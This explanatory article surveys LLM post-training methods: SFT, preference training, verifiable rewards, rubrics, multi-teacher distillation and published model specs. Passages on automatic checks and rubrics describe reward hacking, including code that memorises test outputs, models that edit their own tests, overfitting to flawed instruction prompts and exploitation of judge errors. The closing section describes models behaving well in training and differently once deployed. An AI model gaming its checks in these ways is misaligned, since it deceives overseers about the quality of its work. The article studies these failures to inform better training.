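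*Best of Both Worlds* (2026) uses a fine-tuned encoder, RoBERTa, to sort survey responses into topics, and passes a response to GPT-3.5 only when RoBERTa's confidence is below 0.5. The combination reached an F1 of 97.5% at 4.4% of the cost of using GPT-3.5 for every response. The reverse order would be riskier, because an overconfident assistant would rarely send the responses it misclassified to the encoder.

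## How does the need differ for summarisation, translation, mathematics and code?

Summaries, translations, programs and worked solutions fall between free writing and labelling because each can take many acceptable forms but can also be plainly wrong. The tasks differ in how much of the answer software can check.

| Task | What a program can check | What it can't easily check |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Length, words shared with a reference summary | Whether the summary has the main points and gets them right |
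| Translation | Numbers, date formats, similarity to a reference translation | Tone, idiom, ambiguous passages |
| Code | Whether the program passes its tests | Untested cases, security, ease of maintenance |
| Mathematics | The final answer | Whether the working is sound and easy to follow |

### Summarisation

In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. For demonstrations, they used the short summaries that Reddit users had added to their own posts. They otherwise followed the method OpenAI later used for InstructGPT, with more than 60,000 comparisons between summaries.

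Labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had received only SFT. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, but correcting for length reduced their lead by only about 5 percentage points. They also summarised news articles nearly as well as people did, without any training on news summaries.

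The researchers also tried optimising ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. They sampled many summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. As they sampled more summaries per post, people's ratings of the chosen summaries peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when the researchers used the reward model to choose.

Suppose the reference summary is "My landlord kept the deposit and I want it back." The summary "My landlord kept the deposit and I don't want it back" has a ROUGE-L score of 0.95, although it reverses the meaning. "How can I recover a deposit my landlord refuses to return?" is a good summary but scores 0.19.

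The comparison with SFT was less fair than the one with ROUGE, because the SFT model had learned from Reddit users' summaries, which vary in quality. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that they could have spent the same labelling time on better demonstrations, but didn't test this. Their result shows that training on human comparisons can make a model better than mediocre demonstrations alone would, but not that comparisons are the best use of the money.

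### Translation

Translation has large collections of human demonstrations, but SFT can't teach a model to reject the errors in them. *InPars+* (2025) describes a remedy that Xu and colleagues proposed in 2024, contrastive preference optimisation (CPO). CPO compares the human reference translation of each text with one from a stronger model, such as GPT-4, and one from the model being trained. An automatic quality measure that doesn't use the reference as a standard determines which translations are preferred and rejected, so the human translation can be rejected.

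*Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) cites five studies in which preference training made translations more faithful to the source's meaning and more natural to read. Some preference pairs in this field come from people and others from automatic metrics.

The most useful evidence comes from *Tower+* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025), which follows one family of models through every stage of training. The researchers started with open base models and continued pretraining them on 32 billion tokens, a third of them translated text. They then applied SFT on 1.3 million examples, 22% of them translation tasks, followed by preference training and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

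Some of the preference pairs came from professional linguists. When a linguist had corrected an earlier model's translation, the corrected version became the preferred response and the original the rejected one. Such a pair is more informative than two unrelated translations because its two versions differ mostly where the linguist fixed errors.

A program built other preference pairs from 24 translations that the model wrote of each text. It scored each translation with COMET-22, an automatic measure, using the others as references. The highest-scoring translation became the preferred response and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. Rei and colleagues then checked each choice with a different measure and a language model, because a policy can learn the quirks of a single measure.

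Whether preference training beat SFT depended on the method. DPO improved translation little or not at all. Weighted preference optimisation (WPO), a variant that gives more weight to responses the current policy is likely to generate, substantially improved translation, chat and instruction following. The weighting may have helped because many of the responses in the general-purpose preference pairs came from other models. Training with verifiable rewards did not measurably improve translation.

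The extra pretraining helped a great deal with less common languages. It raised the translation score by 0.77 points for seven widely used languages but by 3.3 points across all 24 target languages and variants. Preference training can't easily make up for a lack of text in a language, because the model must already produce some decent translations for raters to choose.

The finished 72-billion-parameter model also suggests that preferences matter more for chat. Its predecessor, Tower-v2, had no WPO stage.

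| Model | Translation, 7 languages | Translation, 15 languages | Chat win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower-v2, 70B | 86.4 | 83.9 | 4.0% |
| Tower+, 72B | 86.7 | 83.3 | 54.5% |

The two models differ in base model and SFT data, so the table can't isolate the effect of preferences. Rei and colleagues attribute the small drop across 15 languages to the newer base model. The translation scores come from XCOMET, which is in the same family of measures as COMET-22, so part of WPO's gain could reflect traits that these measures score highly.

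### Demonstrations or comparisons?

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, tested how to split a fixed data budget between demonstrations and comparisons, a question Stiennon and colleagues had left open.

One study included more than 1,000 fine-tuning experiments on summarisation, general helpfulness, following precise instructions and school mathematics. Each experiment used between 100 and 20,000 training examples for a task, with 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of them used for SFT and the rest for DPO. The main models were the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. GPT-4o judged the summaries and helpful answers against references, and programs checked the instruction-following and mathematics answers.

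SFT alone worked best with fewer than about 1,000 examples. With more examples, results generally improved as the share of comparisons rose, provided that some SFT came first. Replacing DPO with KTO gave similar patterns.

The way training data is split between SFT and preference comparisons could matter more than the total amount. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, models trained on 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons) did about as well as models trained on 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons).

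For summarisation, the demonstrations were Reddit users' own summaries, while the comparisons came from the labellers in the 2020 study. Comparisons may therefore have worked better partly because the labellers were more careful than the Reddit users.

These splits assume that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. When Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to create mathematics data, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a comparison $0.0011. For human work, they cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison. They simulated price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Spending most of the money on demonstrations was worthwhile only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

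The study covers models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and preference training on fixed datasets. In mathematics, the best split of the budget between SFT and preference training was only modestly better than using the whole budget for SFT. This fits the single-answer argument, since a correct worked solution shows most of what the model needs to learn.

### Why mathematics needs a start from SFT

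Skipping SFT hurt mathematics most. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold start problem. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples, of which 1,000, 100 or none were demonstrations. Using less than 10% of the budget for SFT improved results on analytical tests such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 15 to 20%. The gain from adding demonstrations was more gradual for following precise instructions.

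To see what had gone wrong, the researchers read 50 of the model's responses to GSM8K problems. The base model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when the system message specified steps in a set format. After DPO without SFT, the model gave some step-by-step answers, but it didn't learn the format and solved only a few more problems. After SFT on 1,000 examples, it used the format and solved many more.

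Writing out the working matters for mathematics because a model computes each token from the ones before it. If it writes "17 × 6 = 102" and then "102 − 15 = 87", the second step can use the first result. A model that answers immediately has to do the whole calculation before its first token. Leaving out the working therefore often makes the answer wrong, whereas a summary in the wrong style may still be usable.

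DPO is poorly suited to teaching a model to show its working. Raghavendra and colleagues point out that DPO penalises moving away from the reference model, here a base model that rarely shows its working. Lowering β, which weakens the penalty, improved the mathematics scores slightly. The paired data may also contribute, because when both responses include working, much of the format cancels out of DPO's loss. SFT has no such penalty, and its loss doesn't compare pairs of responses.

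### Rewards from automatic checks

A mathematics problem with a known answer doesn't need a reward model. A program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one and give a reward of 1 or 0. For code, it can run what the model wrote against a set of tests. In the Tülu 3 recipe, Lambert and colleagues named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The best-known example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO to a base model, with no SFT. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the response kept the working separate from the answer. DeepSeek reported that the share of AIME 2024 problems the model solved rose from 15.6% to over 70%. AIME is a hard competition for school students. During training, the model began to write much longer working and to check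 its own steps.

R1-Zero's success is compatible with the cold start problem because the model learned from its own attempts instead of a fixed dataset. Its base model, which was far larger than 8 billion parameters, already solved some hard problems, so training could make the steps in those successful attempts more likely.

GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem, so it only works if some attempts succeed. With 16 attempts, a model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 1.6% chance of at least one success, while a model that solves it 10% of the time has an 81% chance. A little SFT can therefore make many more problems useful for training.

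DeepSeek went back to SFT for R1 itself. Lambert describes four stages:

1. SFT on reasoning examples, which DeepSeek sampled from R1-Zero and heavily filtered.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until scores stopped improving much.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters reasoning and one quarter general requests. The model wrote many responses and DeepSeek kept the good ones.
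4. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks for reasoning problems and reward models for general preferences.

Later training stages supply much of what a correctness check leaves out. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, which didn't affect its reward. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language. DeepSeek found that this slightly lowered accuracy, but kept the reward because readers preferred the result.

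Checking only the final answer can't detect bad reasoning, so a solution in which two mistakes cancel out gets full reward. The reward is also the same whether the solution would help a struggling pupil or confuse them. There is no answer key for deciding whether to give the pupil the answer or a hint.

Tests for code have similar gaps. If the tests for a sorting function contain only three lists, a program that stores the three expected results will pass. More tests would catch this, but they still wouldn't show whether another programmer could maintain the code or whether the user needed a sorting function. Højmark and colleagues studied models that had even learned to edit the tests.

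Badly written checks can also reward the wrong behavior. In the last stage of *Tower+*, GRPO raised scores on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. Rei and colleagues found that several training prompts were badly formatted, yet the reward still required exact compliance. The gain disappeared after they removed such prompts, which suggests that the model had overfitted to the benchmark.

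### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response, often with points for each. It suits tasks that have no single right answer but have parts that someone can judge separately. A program checks the criteria it can, a language model judges the rest, and the total score is the reward.

For example, a rubric for summarising the minutes of a meeting might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Summary A | Summary B |
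|---|---|---|---|
| States the decision | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives the correct deadline | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Adds nothing that isn't in the minutes | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Has fewer than 100 words | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 4 |

Summary B contains an invented deadline. A labeller comparing the two summaries might miss this and choose B because it is shorter. With the rubric, the judge checks for invented facts, and the developer can see why a response lost points. OpenAI used a simple rubric of this kind for GPT-4's refusals.

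Rubrics are only partly verifiable. Word counts are exact, but the language model may misjudge whether the summary adds a fact, and a policy can learn to exploit such errors. The rubric also doesn't measure anything its author left out, so Summary A could be rude about people at the meeting and still score 9. Someone must also choose the weights, which here treat an invented fact as four times as bad as a long summary.

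*Tower+* describes two kinds of training example in which a program checks part of a translation task. In the first, the model translates a text and follows a rule, such as writing dates as month, day and year, and the program checks the format. Rei and colleagues used this check only for the rule, since it doesn't measure translation quality. In the second, the model compares two translations, explains its assessment and picks one. It is rewarded if its choice matches the stored preference data. The program can check this match exactly, but the preference data comes from earlier judgements by linguists and automatic measures.

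### Pipelines in 2026

Lambert's December 2026 lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, groups post-training into SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Large reinforcement learning runs now cover about a million environments, many of which let the model act as an agent, and use more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks.

The balance of computing has shifted quickly. The table uses Lambert's figures, in millions of GPU-hours. Reflection AI developed Beam, and Thinking Machines developed Inkling 2 Small.

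| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 2.66 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 | about 7.1 | over 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 0.11 (estimate) | about 0.44 | about 4 |

GPU-hours overstate the number of calculations in reinforcement learning, because the processors spend much of the time generating responses, which uses less of their capacity. The figures also don't measure how important human preferences are. Running an agent on an hour-long task takes far more computing than scoring a chat reply with a reward model.

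Many developers now train specialist models and then combine them into one. The specialists all start from the same SFT model, and each gets more SFT and extensive reinforcement learning in its own domain, such as mathematics or coding. A single student model then learns from all of them through multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

In this last step, the student writes a response and the specialist for that domain computes its own probability for each token. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the specialist gives it 0.9, the signal is ln(0.9/0.5) = +0.59, and training makes the token more likely. If the specialist gives it 0.05 instead, the signal is −2.30, and training makes the token less likely. The student gets a signal for every token, whereas a check of the final answer gives one reward for the whole response. The student is also trained on its own text, unlike in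 ordinary SFT.

The report on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash was the first to describe this method in its current form. According to Lambert, Kimi K3 combines nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each combine more than ten. The lecture also includes the latest GPT models among those made this way. Recipes still vary. GLM-5, for example, went through three stages of reinforcement learning before its merger.

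Training specialist models separately makes it easier to match the training to the task. A mathematics specialist can learn from automatic checks while a chat specialist learns from preferences, with less risk that the reward for one skill harms the other. The student model still has to combine these skills, so a developer needs to check that it doesn't use the style of one task in another, such as writing like a mathematical proof when a user is grieving.

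### Written guides to behavior

People still choose the problems, write the tests and rubrics, and compare responses where no check exists. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that leading developers around the world have begun to publish guides to what this training should aim for, although there is little independent advice on writing them.

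OpenAI's guide is the Model Spec, which it first published in 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company trains models towards the guide and tests them against it. A few hard rules protect against serious harm, and users and developers can't override them. Most of the rest are defaults. For example, the model shouldn't normally insult a user, but it may if the user asks for a roast.

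The guide also pairs example responses that follow its rules with ones that break them. In one pair, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The good response supplies a plan, and the bad one first demands an ethical justification. Such a pair could be used as preference data, but it could equally be used to show labellers how to judge hundreds of similar requests. OpenAI says the guide is mainly for people to read and doesn't set out how its models are trained.

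OpenAI distinguishes between tasks in much the same way as the evidence on training suggests. A capable model can often do without detailed rules where success is objective, as in mathematics. An earlier version of OpenAI's guide to model behaviour told models to show their working before answering hard calculations, but they now learn this through reinforcement learning. Intelligence alone isn't enough to decide how to balance honesty against kindness, or which requests to refuse, because people disagree about the right answer.

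OpenAI reorganised the guide in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that it also drops most of the style rules.

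One passage concerns a user who may later regret sending an angry email. The model can mention the possible regret and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision. A unit test can't score the model's response. A rubric could check whether the response mentioned the risk, but people would still have to judge whether it was helpful or nagging.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, argues that several rules already settle many of the new examples, so these examples don't teach what to do in hard cases. Preference data has the same problem, since easy pairs hardly change a reward model. Mowshowitz also objects to treating "love humanity" as a style rule that OpenAI could retire, and contrasts the Model Spec's principles of action with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution.

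A better guide doesn't guarantee better behavior. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because the text can be newer than the latest training. Training also can't cover every situation, and it sometimes produces behavior that the guide forbids. A model may give the right responses in training for the wrong reasons, then act differently in new situations. OpenAI has published test scenarios to look for such gaps. It also says that different parts of the guide, such as safety limits, personality and expressing uncertainty, often need different training methods.
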